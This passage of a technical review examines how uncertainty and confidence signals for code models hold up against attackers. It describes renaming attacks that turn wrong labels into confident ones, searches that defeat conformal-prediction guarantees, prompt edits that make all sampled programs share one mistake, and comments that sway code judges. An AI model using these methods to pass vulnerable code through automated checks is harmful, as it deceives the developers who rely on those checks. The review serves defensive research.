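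A signal can look almost perfectly calibrated and still hardly help a tool choose which predictions to accept. The clearest example is mutual information on the defect task. Isotonic regression reduced its ECE to between 0.10% and 0.95%, among the lowest values in the study, but its AUARC was between 0.772 and 0.843, about the range that random ranking would produce across the seven models.

Recalibration is a limited defence for the same reason. If an attack raises the confidence of a wrong answer above that of a right one, no strictly increasing curve can reverse their order. In the earlier example of 100 patches, an attacker raised 10 wrong patches to 94% confidence, which left 60 patches at that level, 47 of them correct. If the operator then fits a new curve using correct labels for all 100, the curve maps 94% to 78% and 46% to 57.5%, the share of correct patches in each group. ECE falls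 from 0.14 to zero, but AUC stays at 0.62, and the higher-confidence group still contains 13 wrong patches.

Recalibration does change what a tool with a fixed threshold accepts. In this example, the tool would accept none of the 60 patches at a threshold of 90% and all of them at 75%. Deferring every patch is safer than accepting 13 wrong ones, but it makes the tool useless. This recalibration also requires labelled examples of the attack, because a curve fitted to data from before the attack would leave the 94% confidence unchanged.

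An operator could also fit separate curves for "safe" and "vulnerable" verdicts. This can change the order between the two groups, but not the order within the "safe" group, which contains both the attacker's functions and harmless ones. Separating these two kinds of function requires a signal with new information.

Isotonic regression is a partial exception to the argument because its curve has level steps. Many different scores can end up with the same recalibrated value, which Rathnasuriya and Yang call bucket collapse. Suppose 40 functions with scores between 0.90 and 0.95 all receive 0.80. A tool that can select only 20 of them must choose arbitrarily, even if the original scores ranked them well. Small changes in the original score have no effect within a step, but a tiny change at its edge can move a function a long way. An attacker who can see the recalibrated score would notice these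 jumps.

### Renaming attacks and the confidence of the wrong label

Researchers have attacked code classifiers by renaming variables since at least 2019. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, describe a method called DAMP for an attacker who can compute gradients in the target model or a similar one. The attacker picks a variable and a wrong label, then calculates:

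v′ = v − η · ∇ᵥ J(θ, c, y_bad)

Here v is a list with one entry for every name in the model's vocabulary, set to 1 for the current name and 0 for the rest. J is the model's training loss on the code c, computed as if the wrong label y_bad were correct. θ is the model's weights, which stay fixed, and η is the step size. The attacker chooses the name with the highest value in the result, v′, renames the variable throughout the function and checks the model's label. If the label isn't y_bad, the attacker repeats the calculation from the new name. A variation only tries to move the model away from the correct label and accepts any wrong one.

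The main target was code2vec, a model that reads the body of a Java method and predicts the method's name from about 200,000 options. When code2vec had named a method correctly, renaming one variable changed the prediction 94% of the time, and adding one unused variable with a carefully chosen name changed it 78% of the time. A graph-based model that predicts which variable belongs in a blank in C# code was harder to fool, and renaming an unrelated variable made it choose wrongly 42% of the time.

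Later attacks need less access. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, use the results of past attacks to guide the search for new names. They attacked 18 models built on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. Rathnasuriya and Yang's comparison also includes CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT.

Studies of such attacks usually report how often the label changes, but the model's confidence in the new label depends on when the attack stops searching. With two labels, the verdict changes as soon as the probability of "safe" passes 50%. An attacker who stops there may get only a low-confidence error, which the tool sends to a person. Earlier work on images found the same weakness in attacks that stop at the first wrong answer.

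Suppose a detector gives a vulnerable function an 80% probability of being vulnerable, and each successful renaming of a variable divides the odds of "vulnerable" by about 1.65. After three renamings, the detector classifies the function as safe with 53% confidence, and a tool with a 90% confidence threshold would defer the prediction. After eight, confidence in "safe" is 93%, and the tool would accept the prediction. Real renamings have less regular effects, and some functions may not have enough variables for eight renamings.

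Yefet and colleagues stopped their search once the label changed and don't report the average confidence of the wrong labels. They give the new label's probability for nine renamings on code2vec. These probabilities range from 51.55% to 99.99%, and six are above 90%. The examples show that a single renaming can produce a confident error, but they were included to illustrate the method, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

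One of the nine shows how a confidence threshold can fail. The original method counts how often a string appears in a list, and code2vec correctly named it `count` with a probability of 42.77%. After the attacker renamed the parameter `target` to `thisentry`, the model predicted `contains` with a probability of 99.99%. A tool with a 90% threshold would have deferred the right answer and accepted the wrong one. When the attacker renamed `array` to `orderedlist` instead, the model predicted `sort` with a probability of 51.55%, which the same tool would have deferred.

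An attacker can turn this method into an overconfidence attack by changing only the stopping rule. Code classifiers commonly use cross-entropy as their training loss, which for the label "safe" is −log p(safe), so lowering the loss raises confidence in "safe". The attacker repeats the same calculation until confidence passes the tool's threshold or no names are left to try.

An attacker who has changed the label by replacing one name may have plenty left, and could use them to raise the model's confidence. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) found that replacing a single identifier was enough to cause an error in many cases. The most effective places to rename depended on the task. When models had to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing, replacing names in `for`, `if` and `try` statements was more likely to cause an error. Research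 on these attacks tends to favor changing fewer names, however. Zhang and colleagues, for example, count it as an advantage that their method replaces fewer variables than earlier ones, which makes the change harder to notice.

Many attackers wouldn't need to change the label, because the detector already classifies their vulnerable function as safe. In Rathnasuriya and Yang's tests, the four larger models flagged only 40% to 55% of the vulnerable functions in Devign. DAMP's evaluation leaves out these missed functions because it starts from correct predictions. They may be the easiest targets when a tool defers doubtful verdicts.

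Random renaming is a poor substitute for such a search, because the unselected names that Le and colleagues used lowered confidence in wrong answers on about as many tasks as they raised it. To measure the risk, researchers could record the tool's confidence in "safe" when the label first changes and again after a fixed number of further attempts. At each point, they could report the share of vulnerable functions that pass the tool's threshold and compare it with the share that pass after the same number of random renamings.

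Yefet and colleagues also tested defences by whether the label changed. One defence looks for the variable name that fits least well with the other names in the function and hides it from the model if it is too unusual. With this filter, 74% of code2vec's correct predictions survived the untargeted renaming attack, compared with 6% without it. F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, fell by about 2 points on unmodified code. But the attacker in this test didn't know about the filter. An attacker who did would search only among ordinary-looking names, and might still find one that raises the model's confidence.

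A stronger defence hides every variable name, both in training and in use. The model then receives the same input whatever the attacker calls the variables, so neither the label nor the confidence can change, however the attacker searches for names. This guarantee covers only the hidden names, so an attacker could still add code or reorder statements. The defence also lowered code2vec's F1 by 9.6 points. The loss may be different for a language model, since placeholders lowered accuracy on some of the code-reading tasks discussed earlier and made no difference on others.

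### Edits that should change the score

Renaming identifiers should not change a detector's score, but fixing the vulnerability should lower the probability of "vulnerable", even though the fix is often an equally small edit. A detector whose score stays the same after both edits would pass a renaming test and still be useless, so it helps to measure the response to both.

*ObliVul* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for 422 pairs of C and C++ functions, each made up of a vulnerable version and its fixed version. The detector starts from the warnings of a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. A language model then identifies the conditions that would make each warning a real vulnerability, such as a missing bounds check. The system adds or removes the corresponding protection in a graph of the program and tests how the risk changes.

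On average, the risk score fell from 0.61 before the fix to 0.25 after it. But the fixed version had the higher score in 71 pairs (16.8%), and the two scores were equal in another 77 (18.2%), so the fix did not lower the score in about a third of the pairs. Other detectors did worse on a related measure. CodeBERT labelled both versions vulnerable in every pair. If it gave the same label to all code, a renaming test would have found that label perfectly stable.

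These failures occurred without an attacker, but they suggest what one might exploit. If the score doesn't change when a developer adds the missing check, it must depend largely on other features of the function. An attacker may be able to change some of those features without removing the vulnerability, but the pairs alone don't show which ones.

Tan and colleagues also tested selective prediction by plotting error against coverage before and after temperature scaling. The error rate rose with coverage, so confidence did help to separate reliable predictions from unreliable ones. However, the curves use scores that combine the detector's outputs for the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function, and someone reviewing new code doesn't have a fixed version. The curves may therefore make the detector look more useful for deferral than it would be in practice.

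Comparing the curves before and after temperature scaling adds little, because they should be identical apart from ties and rounding. With two labels, temperature scaling usually multiplies the log-odds by a positive constant, which preserves the labels at a 50% cut-off and the ranking of predictions by confidence.

### Conformal prediction and its assumption

Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend using validation data to choose the threshold that accepts the most predictions while keeping the error rate among them below a target. The result should then be checked on separate test data. For security, they suggest tracking how often the tool accepts a vulnerable function as safe. These measurements estimate the risk on similar code. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to provide a mathematical guarantee rather than an estimate.

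The method returns a set of labels that it can't rule out, instead of a single label. For a detector, the set can contain "safe", "vulnerable", both or, with some settings, neither. The guarantee is about how often the set contains the true label. Statisticians call this share "coverage", but that word means something else in selective prediction, so "inclusion rate" is clearer.

Suppose a team has 99 labeled functions that it didn't use to train the detector. It scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to the true label, so a confident correct prediction scores close to 0 and a confident error close to 1. The team then takes the 95th smallest score, q. For a new function, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at most q, meaning its probability is at least 1 − q.

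The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 99 old functions and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new function's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, ignoring ties. It is among the lowest 95 with probability 95/100, and when it is, the set contains the true label. For n labelled functions and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score in place ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The guarantee holds even if the detector is badly calibrated.

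The method has to return larger sets when the detector is inaccurate. CodeBERT is wrong on about 37% of the Devign functions, and when it prefers the wrong label, the method can include the true one only by returning both. To include the true label 95% of the time, the method would therefore have to return both labels for at least 32% of functions.

If q is 0.8, the method returns "safe" alone whenever its probability is above 80%. A tool that accepts single-label sets and defers the others is therefore using an ordinary confidence threshold set by conformal prediction. The order-preservation argument applies here too, so the method can move the threshold but can't rank the functions better than the original score does.

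A 95% inclusion rate also doesn't mean that 95% of accepted predictions are right. If the method returns both labels for 60 of 100 functions, those sets automatically contain the correct label. All five failures may be among the other 40, in which case 12.5% of accepted predictions are wrong. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each label separately. If 10% of functions are vulnerable, the method can reach 95% overall by always including the correct label for safe functions and missing it for half of the vulnerable ones. A team can avoid this by calculating a separate q from the vulnerable functions.

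An attacker breaks the assumption behind all of these calculations. Suppose the detector gives a vulnerable function a 35% chance of being vulnerable. With q = 0.8, the set contains both labels, and the tool defers. The attacker tries 200 renamings and submits the one with the lowest probability of "vulnerable", say 12%. The score for "vulnerable" is then 0.88, above q, so the set contains only "safe" and the tool accepts the function. Because the attacker selected this version for its extreme score, and the 99 calibration functions were not selected that way, its score is no longer equally likely to take every place in the ranking.

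The team could apply the same search to its own vulnerable functions before it calculates q. If attackers then used the same search on similar functions, their scores would again be exchangeable with the team's, and the guarantee for vulnerable functions would return. But q would rise, so the tool would also defer more harmless code. An attacker who tried 2,000 renamings instead of 200, or added unused code, would break exchangeability again.

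### Conformal prediction on device firmware

Even without an attacker, code from a new project can break exchangeability. *Cross-Corpus Evaluation of Generalizable Vulnerability Detection in IoT Firmware* (Rumman, Islam and Rahman, 2026) tests conformal prediction on a detector for firmware, the software built into devices such as sensors and routers. The inclusion rate stayed within 1.2 points of the 95% target with a version designed to withstand distribution shift, but was 8 to 11 points too low with standard methods.

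With an inclusion rate of 84% to 87%, the true label is missing from 13% to 16% of the sets, about three times the permitted 5%. If the result is sound, a team that ignored the shift would be relying on a guarantee that no longer held.

The result is hard to assess, however, because Rumman and colleagues describe it in only one sentence. They don't explain how the more robust version works, which standard methods they compared it with, what data they used for calibration, what kind of shift they tested or how large the sets were. A method can always raise its inclusion rate by returning both labels more often, so the improvement might come with many more deferrals.

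For altered code, the paper reports only the detector's accuracy, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses. Renaming identifiers lowered the coefficient from 0.73 to 0.63, and changing the compiler or its optimisation settings lowered it to 0.60. The paper doesn't describe any search for names that would harm the detector's performance. It gives a Brier score of 0.09 for the detector but no separate score after renaming, so it doesn't show whether confidence fell along with accuracy or stayed high.

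Correcting for distribution shift is also easier than defending against an attack. With enough new code to estimate how it differs from the calibration set, a team can, for example, give more weight to functions in the set that resemble the new code. But an attacker can choose the next edit after the team has made that correction, and may submit a function unlike any in the calibration set.

Such an attack could go unnoticed in the average inclusion rate. Suppose 1% of submitted functions come from an attacker who always succeeds, while the method still includes the true label for 95% of the rest. The overall rate falls by 0.95 points, to 94.05%. That drop is smaller than the 1.2-point deviation in the firmware test, so a team that monitored only this average would see nothing unusual.

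## Uncertainty in code generation: token probabilities and agreement between programs

When a model writes a program instead of choosing a label, its uncertainty must be estimated from many token probabilities or from agreement between several programs. An attacker who wants to distort either signal will usually manipulate the prompt.

### Token entropy under altered prompts

*Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether token probabilities near the start of a response predict whether the finished program will fail. Many of the prompts contained typos or had been reworded, but the researchers didn't choose these changes for their effect on the probabilities.

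They recorded two numbers at each token. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

The probability gap is the difference in probability between the most likely token and the second most likely. If two tokens have a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit and the gap is zero. If one token has 50% and 50 others have 1% each, the entropy is 3.8 bits, but the gap is 49 percentage points. High entropy isn't always a warning sign in code. A model may spread its probability over ten variable names that would all work, then give 99% to a wrong comparison operator.

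The tasks were 210 hard Python problems from the MHPP benchmark and 298 from BigCodeBench. Liu and colleagues altered only the task descriptions, not the function names or parameters. They made three kinds of change to characters (random capitals, swapped letters and replaced letters) and three to words (added synonyms, substituted synonyms and changed word endings). They also translated whole descriptions into another language and back. The models wrote the code either directly or after a pseudocode plan.

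In one example, irregular capitals in the description of a scheduling problem led Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write a different algorithm. Its program for the original text put all the tasks in a queue ordered by processing time, while its program for the altered text was a simulation that tracked the current time. Neither program is correct as printed, because the first ignores when tasks start and the second never removes finished tasks from its list, so its loop doesn't end.

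On average, the alterations changed the share of solved tasks by 10% to 16% of its original value when models wrote code directly, and by 6% to 22% when they planned first. These averages measure the size of each change, whether it was a gain or a loss. Some are based on very few solved tasks. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved about 22 of the BigCodeBench tasks (7.4%) at the first attempt, so a 16% change there is three or four tasks.

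To predict failure, Liu and colleagues used the first 30% to 40% of the tokens in each response.

| Model | Correlation between entropy and failure | p-value | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, probability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | −0.08 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | −0.04 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.19 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The paper's text gives a more favourable AUROC than its table, 0.55 to 0.60. Under the paper's definition, values below 0.5 mean that failed programs tended to have lower entropy. Liu and colleagues note that one can reverse the score's direction, which would turn the table's values into 0.52 to 0.57, but a tool would then have to treat high entropy as a sign of success. None of the correlations is statistically significant, and the p-value for GPT-OSS-20B implies only about 90 data points, so the safest reading is that early entropy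 barely predicted failure.

Liu and colleagues raised the AUROC to between 0.66 and 0.69 by combining several early measurements in a logistic regression. They don't say whether they tested the regression on tasks they hadn't used to fit it. Even if they did, the result is no better than the best scores Rathnasuriya and Yang found on short programming problems.

These figures also don't separate the original prompts from the altered ones, so they can't show whether the alterations made the signal worse. The paper directly compares only the position of the first sharp rise in entropy, relative to points such as the start of the code. None of the seven alterations moved it significantly; the lowest p-value was 0.055, for random capitals. But an alteration could change the height of an entropy spike without moving it, and a tool with a threshold depends on that height.

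To test resilience, researchers would calculate AUROC separately for the original and altered versions of the same tasks. In an adaptive test, they would also try many rewordings of each task and keep the one that gives a failing program the lowest entropy.

### Grouping programs by what they do

Semantic entropy for code ignores the text of the programs and compares their behaviour. The tool draws several programs for the same prompt, with enough randomness that they can differ. It runs all of them on the same inputs and puts two programs in the same group if their outputs match on every input. If pⱼ is the share of programs in group j, the semantic entropy is:

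H = −Σⱼ pⱼ · ln pⱼ

One task in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, asks for the even digits between two numbers. Suppose a model writes five programs for it. Three correctly return only the even digits in the range (2, 4, 6 or 8), and two return every even integer in the range. For the range from 8 to 13, the first three return [8] and the other two return [8, 10, 12]. These outputs have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, so the entropy is 0.6 · 0.51 + 0.4 · 0.92 = 0.67 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy is 0 if all five programs return the same output, even if that output is the incorrect [8, 10, 12].

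Running the programs compares them only on the inputs the tool has chosen. Symbolic execution instead treats the input as an unknown and works out the conditions under which a program takes each path. A solver can then look for an input on which two programs give different outputs. This can reveal rare differences, but it takes more computation, and programs with many loops or branches can have too many paths to examine.

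Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, group programs by symbolic execution and weight each program by its length-adjusted token probabilities instead of counting every program equally. This uses more information from the model, but anything that distorts the token probabilities can also distort the semantic entropy.

### Measuring how far the programs differ

Semantic entropy treats two groups as simply different, whether they disagree on one input in ten or on all of them. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, add the distance dᵢⱼ between groups i and j, which is the share of inputs on which their outputs differ. Crashes have their own costs. For example, an input counts as 0.6 of a difference if both programs crash with the same type of error. The paper defines two scores:

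SDE = Σᵢ<ⱼ pᵢ · pⱼ · dᵢⱼ

DSDE = Σᵢ≠c pᵢ · dcᵢ

SDE measures disagreement among all the groups. DSDE measures disagreement with group c, which contains the program that the user will receive.

Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Code-MUE*, don't sort programs into fixed groups. For N programs, they build a table with N rows and N columns in which each entry is the share of inputs on which two programs behave identically. They divide the table by N and calculate its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_N, which add up to 1. The uncertainty score is:

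U = −Σₖ λₖ · ln λₖ / ln N

If the programs form groups that disagree on every input, the nonzero eigenvalues are simply the groups' shares, and U is the semantic entropy divided by its maximum. If the groups agree on most inputs, one eigenvalue is close to 1 and U is close to 0. For groups of three and two that agree on a share s of the inputs, the nonzero eigenvalues are:

λ = (5 ± √(1 + 24s²)) / 10

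The table shows the four scores for five programs, assuming that none of them crashes and that, in a 3 to 2 split, the user receives a program from the larger group.

| Behaviour of the five programs | Semantic entropy | SDE | DSDE | Code-MUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All behave alike | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 2 split, different on 1 of 10 inputs | 0.67 | 0.024 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 3 to 2 split, different on all 10 inputs | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
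| All different on every input | 1.61 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The newer scores distinguish small disagreements from large ones. When all the programs behave alike, every score is 0, whether or not the shared behaviour is correct.

He and colleagues tested their scores mainly on the 1,055 competition problems in LiveCodeBench, with ten programs and ten inputs per problem. They generated the inputs by fuzzing, which randomly changes existing test inputs. The AUROC here measures how well each score predicts whether the first program passes the tests.

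| Model | Problems solved at the first attempt | Semantic entropy, grouped by a language model | SDE | DSDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 30.8% | 0.605 | 0.827 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.2% | 0.607 | 0.826 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.5% | 0.639 | 0.794 | 0.808 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.7% | 0.687 | 0.818 | 0.825 |

The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini are almost identical, and for one baseline not shown here, the two models' results match to three decimal places. This is surprising because their success rates are so different, so it may be safer not to count them as two independent confirmations.

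Most of the improvement probably comes from running the programs rather than from measuring the distance between them. For GPT-4o-mini, another table in the paper gives AUROCs of 0.824 for a score labelled "SE", 0.826 for SDE and 0.844 for DSDE. The "SE" score changes with the time limit for running the programs, so it is presumably ordinary semantic entropy calculated from the same runs.

The scores were less accurate on other benchmarks. DSDE reached 0.752 on MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, and 0.668 on BigCodeBench, where several different outputs can be correct. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 95.3% of the easy LiveCodeBench problems, but the AUROC for detecting its failures was 0.48, no better than chance. He and colleagues attribute this to the small number of failures. Another possible reason is that when a strong model gets an easy problem wrong, it makes the same mistake every time.

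Ren and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with 100 programs and up to 20 inputs per task. They used HumanEval, 200 tasks from MBPP, 200 translations between programming languages from CodeNet, and the 40 faulty programs of QuixBugs, which the models had to repair. Code-MUE ranked tasks better than all its baselines in 26 of 32 comparisons. Its AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.92 on HumanEval, 0.79 to 0.90 on MBPP, 0.66 to 0.91 on CodeNet, and 0.54 to 0.82 on QuixBugs.

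These values aren't comparable with those of He and colleagues, because Ren and colleagues count a task as solved if any of the 100 programs passes. A task with one correct program and 99 wrong ones therefore counts as solved, although a user who received one of the programs at random would have a 99% chance of getting a wrong one.

The headline result, a correlation of −0.99 between uncertainty and correctness for GPT-4.1-mini on HumanEval, may also partly reflect how correctness was measured. The measure appears to be the share of the same 100 programs that pass. When nearly all of them pass, they must behave alike on valid inputs, so uncertainty is almost automatically low. This probably happened on many tasks, since GPT-4.1-mini's programs passed 94% of the time. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence about how often wrong programs agree with one another.

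Neither paper tests prompts with altered task descriptions. He and colleagues call their method robust because it works across models, programming languages, sampling temperatures (the amount of randomness in generation) and sets of inputs. Ren and colleagues vary the model, the type of task and the numbers of programs and inputs.

### When every program makes the same mistake

In Ren and colleagues' results for the even-digits task, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B consistently wrote programs that returned even integers instead of even digits. The uncertainty was 0.0485 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of the programs passed the tests. An example in the prompt used the range from 2 to 8, which fits both readings. Ren and colleagues suggest that the training data contained many more programs for even integers than for even digits. They found a distinct group of cases with uncertainty near zero and no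 correct programs, and describe confident errors of this kind as very common in that group.

He and colleagues describe a problem about pouring water between a glass and a mug, for which eight of ten programs shared one wrong behaviour and the other two shared another. The two groups disagreed on every input. DSDE was 0.80, a clear warning, but only because the program the user would receive came from the smaller group. If it had come from the larger group, DSDE would have been 0.20, and the program would still have been wrong.

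An attacker could use the same weakness by writing a prompt that leads every program to the same mistake. Suppose three of five programs are correct and the other two share an error. The attacker's edit then turns the correct programs, one after another, into copies of the wrong ones:

| Correct programs | Wrong programs | Accuracy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 40% | 0.67 |
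| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 0 | 5 | 0% | 0 |

The entropy never rises as accuracy falls to zero. With an entropy threshold of 0.3, a tool would defer the task before the attack and accept a wrong program after it.

The attack is harder if all five programs are correct at first. The entropy then rises from 0 to 0.67 before falling back to 0 as more programs make the same mistake, so an edit that breaks only two or three programs triggers a warning. Attacks on image classifiers cause a similar rise near a class boundary. An edit that causes a different mistake in each program also triggers a warning. With two correct programs and three that all behave differently, the entropy is 1.33, about twice the earlier value of 0.67.

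The outcome therefore depends on whether a misleading prompt produces the same mistake across programs or different ones. Ren and colleagues show that an ordinary prompt can produce a shared mistake, and Liu and colleagues show that small changes to a description can alter a program's algorithm. These results suggest, but do not establish, that someone could deliberately cause a shared mistake and so lower the entropy. A direct test would measure accuracy and semantic entropy before and after each prompt edit and count the tasks on which both fall.

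Such a test also needs a clear definition of the correct answer. If an attacker writes "return the even integers" in a bug report, a program that does so meets the request. It is wrong only if the real requirement is set elsewhere, such as in the project's documentation or in tests the model hasn't seen. The clearest attacks would use a description that is correct but misleading, for instance one whose examples all fit two readings.

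Running programs removes errors due to wording from the comparison between them. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a function that finds the largest number in a list and another that finds the smallest. Their texts are almost identical, so a method that compares text rates them as similar, but one run separates them. Conversely, programs with the same outputs are treated as the same even if their variable names or comments differ. On unaltered prompts, the comparisons with text-based scores in both papers support this argument.

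An attacker can still influence the programs before their outputs are compared, because the model reads the attacker's words when it writes the code. If those words lead the model to write the same wrong program five times, running all five confirms only that their outputs match.

The weakness also affects tools that use agreement to choose a program. Ren and colleagues select the program that behaves most like the others, assuming that correct programs form the largest cluster. On tasks with at least one correct program, the method's rate of picking a correct one was often above 80%. But if an altered prompt caused the same mistake in 60 of 100 programs, the method would most likely choose one of those 60, even if the other 40 were correct.

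An attacker could also raise uncertainty with a prompt that encourages slow solutions, which could cause a tool to defer correct code. Code-MUE never counts two timeouts as agreement, because programs can run too long for different reasons. In one HumanEval task, the model wrote a correct but extremely slow program, and the uncertainty was high even though the generated programs looked alike. A developer might welcome that warning, since a program that never finishes in practice is of little use.

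### Inputs that miss the difference

The tool can also group two programs that behave differently if it never runs them on an input where their outputs differ. In the even-digits example, all five programs return the same result for any range below 10. If the tool tries only such ranges, the 3 to 2 split becomes a single group and the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.

If two programs differ on a share q of all possible inputs, the chance that N randomly chosen inputs miss every difference is:

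(1 − q)ᴺ

If two programs give different outputs on 5% of inputs, there is about a 60% chance that they will agree on all of ten randomly chosen inputs, and a 36% chance with 20. If they differ only on one particular string, random inputs will almost never include it.

Both papers acknowledge that test inputs can miss part of a program's behaviour. Ren and colleagues write that missing an important part leads to an underestimate of uncertainty. They reduce the risk by using boundary values, such as zero, −1 and the empty list, for about half of the inputs. He and colleagues measured how much of each program their inputs reached. On LiveCodeBench, the inputs ran 87% to 89% of the branches.

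More inputs don't always help. For Code-MUE, raising the number from 4 to 20 increased the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.78. But on a subset of 50 problems, He and colleagues saw no further improvement between 10 and 1,000 inputs. This suggests that a few inputs are enough to reveal ordinary mistakes, but random inputs might still miss a difference that an attacker designed to appear only under a rare condition.

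The source of the inputs matters more when the attacker writes the task description. In Code-MUE, a language model generates typical inputs from the description. If the description of the even-digits task mentions only small numbers, the model may generate only small ranges, and the same text that causes errors in the programs could then hide their disagreement. Including boundary values limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

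A tool could take its inputs from a source that the attacker doesn't control, such as existing tests or records of real use. Results from He and colleagues give a separate reason to do this. When they generated inputs without starting from the benchmark's own tests, the AUROC of DSDE for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.844 to 0.787. Even better inputs can't reveal an error that all the programs share, because the programs then give the same wrong output.

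### Probes of internal states and self-correction

Generating and running many programs takes time, so researchers have tried to predict semantic entropy from a single response. Rakasi and colleagues trained probes to do this on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. For each training task, they calculated the semantic entropy of several programs and labelled it high or low. The probes learned to predict this label from the model's hidden state, either just before the model started to write or near the end of its response.

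Unlike the earlier probes, which distinguish correct code from incorrect code, these learn to predict agreement between programs. If every program made the same mistake on a training task, the task was labeled "low" entropy, and the probe learned to associate similar hidden states with certainty. Unlike sampling, the probe may also be vulnerable to prompt edits that change the hidden state and lower the predicted entropy even though the programs still disagree. This second risk is an inference, and confirming it would require testing the probes against edits chosen to have that effect.

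The probes were only moderately informative to begin with. Their correlations with correctness ranged from −0.20 to −0.48, compared with −0.22 to −0.42 for average token entropy. Rakasi and colleagues report much stronger correlations of 0.84 and 0.78 for a score called P(True), but only 0.30 on the third model. They define P(True) as the share of sampled programs that pass the tests, rather than the probability that a model gives to the word "True". The score therefore uses the same kind of evidence that it is meant to replace.

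Rakasi and colleagues also tested a tool that discarded a program and generated another, up to five times, if the probe's predicted uncertainty was above a threshold. On HumanEval, this lowered the share of solved tasks in every setting, by 3.2 to 9.7 percentage points. They explain that the tool often replaced a correct first program with an incorrect random one.

The reported changes for HumanEval are all multiples of 1/31, which implies that the test set contained 31 problems, so the tool lost between one and three problems in each setting. The direction is consistent, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

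In a tool of this kind, an underconfidence attack could raise the predicted uncertainty of a correct program, making the tool discard it and accept a worse one. An overconfidence attack would lower the predicted uncertainty of a wrong program and stop the tool from replacing it. The experiment shows that unnecessary regeneration can lose correct programs, but an attacker's ability to trigger it has yet to be demonstrated.

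Regenerating programs until one passed the tests raised the share of HumanEval problems solved by up to 26 percentage points. For DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, the share rose from 61% to 87%, but the process took 2.4 times as long. Part of this gain is built into the method, which stops when a program passes the same tests that define success. Still, because tests compare each program's output with the required output, they can catch a mistake that all five programs share, which agreement between the programs would miss.

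### Confidence and vulnerable code

A program can pass every test and still contain a vulnerability. Suppose a model writes 100 programs with 80% confidence in each, and 80 pass their tests, but only 55 are free of vulnerabilities. The confidence is perfectly calibrated as an estimate of whether the programs pass their tests, but 25 percentage points too high as an estimate of whether they are secure. Most calibration studies don't measure security, so a low ECE in those studies doesn't mean that confidence tracks whether generated code is vulnerable.

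Agreement between programs can miss vulnerabilities for the same reason it misses other rare differences. Suppose four of five programs insert a username directly into a database query, and the fifth passes it separately, which is safe. All five return the same record for an ordinary name, so the semantic entropy is 0. Only a name containing database commands would separate the safe program from the others. Code-MUE's typical inputs are unlikely to include such a name, and the boundary values it describes for text are empty or very short strings. If all five programs were vulnerable, the entropy would be 0 even with such a name.

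The study by Liu and colleagues comes closest to testing security under altered prompts. They scanned generated programs with Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known insecure patterns, applying 56 rules to about 2,100 files for each kind of prompt. When the models planned before writing code, the scan found no violations with the original prompts and between 0 and 10 for each type of alteration, with the most from changed word endings. When the models wrote code directly, it found two violations with the original prompts and at most four with any alteration.

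There are too few violations to establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that planning makes models more sensitive to small changes in wording. The number of files matches ten programs for each of the 210 MHPP problems, so all ten violations could come from a single problem. Algorithm puzzles also rarely require a model to write a database query or handle a password. The paper doesn't compare the violations with token entropy, so it's unclear whether confidence fell along with security.

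A direct test would use tasks in which insecure solutions are common and record the model's confidence in each program, whether the program passes its tests, and whether it contains a vulnerability. Repeating this with reworded prompts would show whether an attacker can make the code less secure without changing the confidence. Rewordings that also leave the test results unchanged would be the most dangerous, because neither a test suite nor a calibration study based on it would detect the drop in security.

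## Models that judge whether code is correct

When tests are missing, a tool can use a second model to judge whether a program does what its description requires. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes pipelines in which such a judge ranks candidate patches and decides whether to accept one for merging or ask for human review. The tool treats the verdict "correct" as evidence that the program is right, so the verdict works as a confidence score with only two values. If adding a comment can change the verdict from "incorrect" to "correct", someone can use comments to make wrong code look reliable.

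Let a be the share of submitted programs that are correct, t the share of correct programs that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong programs that it accepts. The accepted-set error is then:

(1 − a) · f / (a · t + (1 − a) · f)

This error can be large even without an attack. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models as judges of 2,686 Java and Python functions. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 50% of the wrong ones. If half of all submissions were wrong, a third of the code it accepted would be wrong even if it accepted every correct function.

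### Six changes that leave behaviour alone

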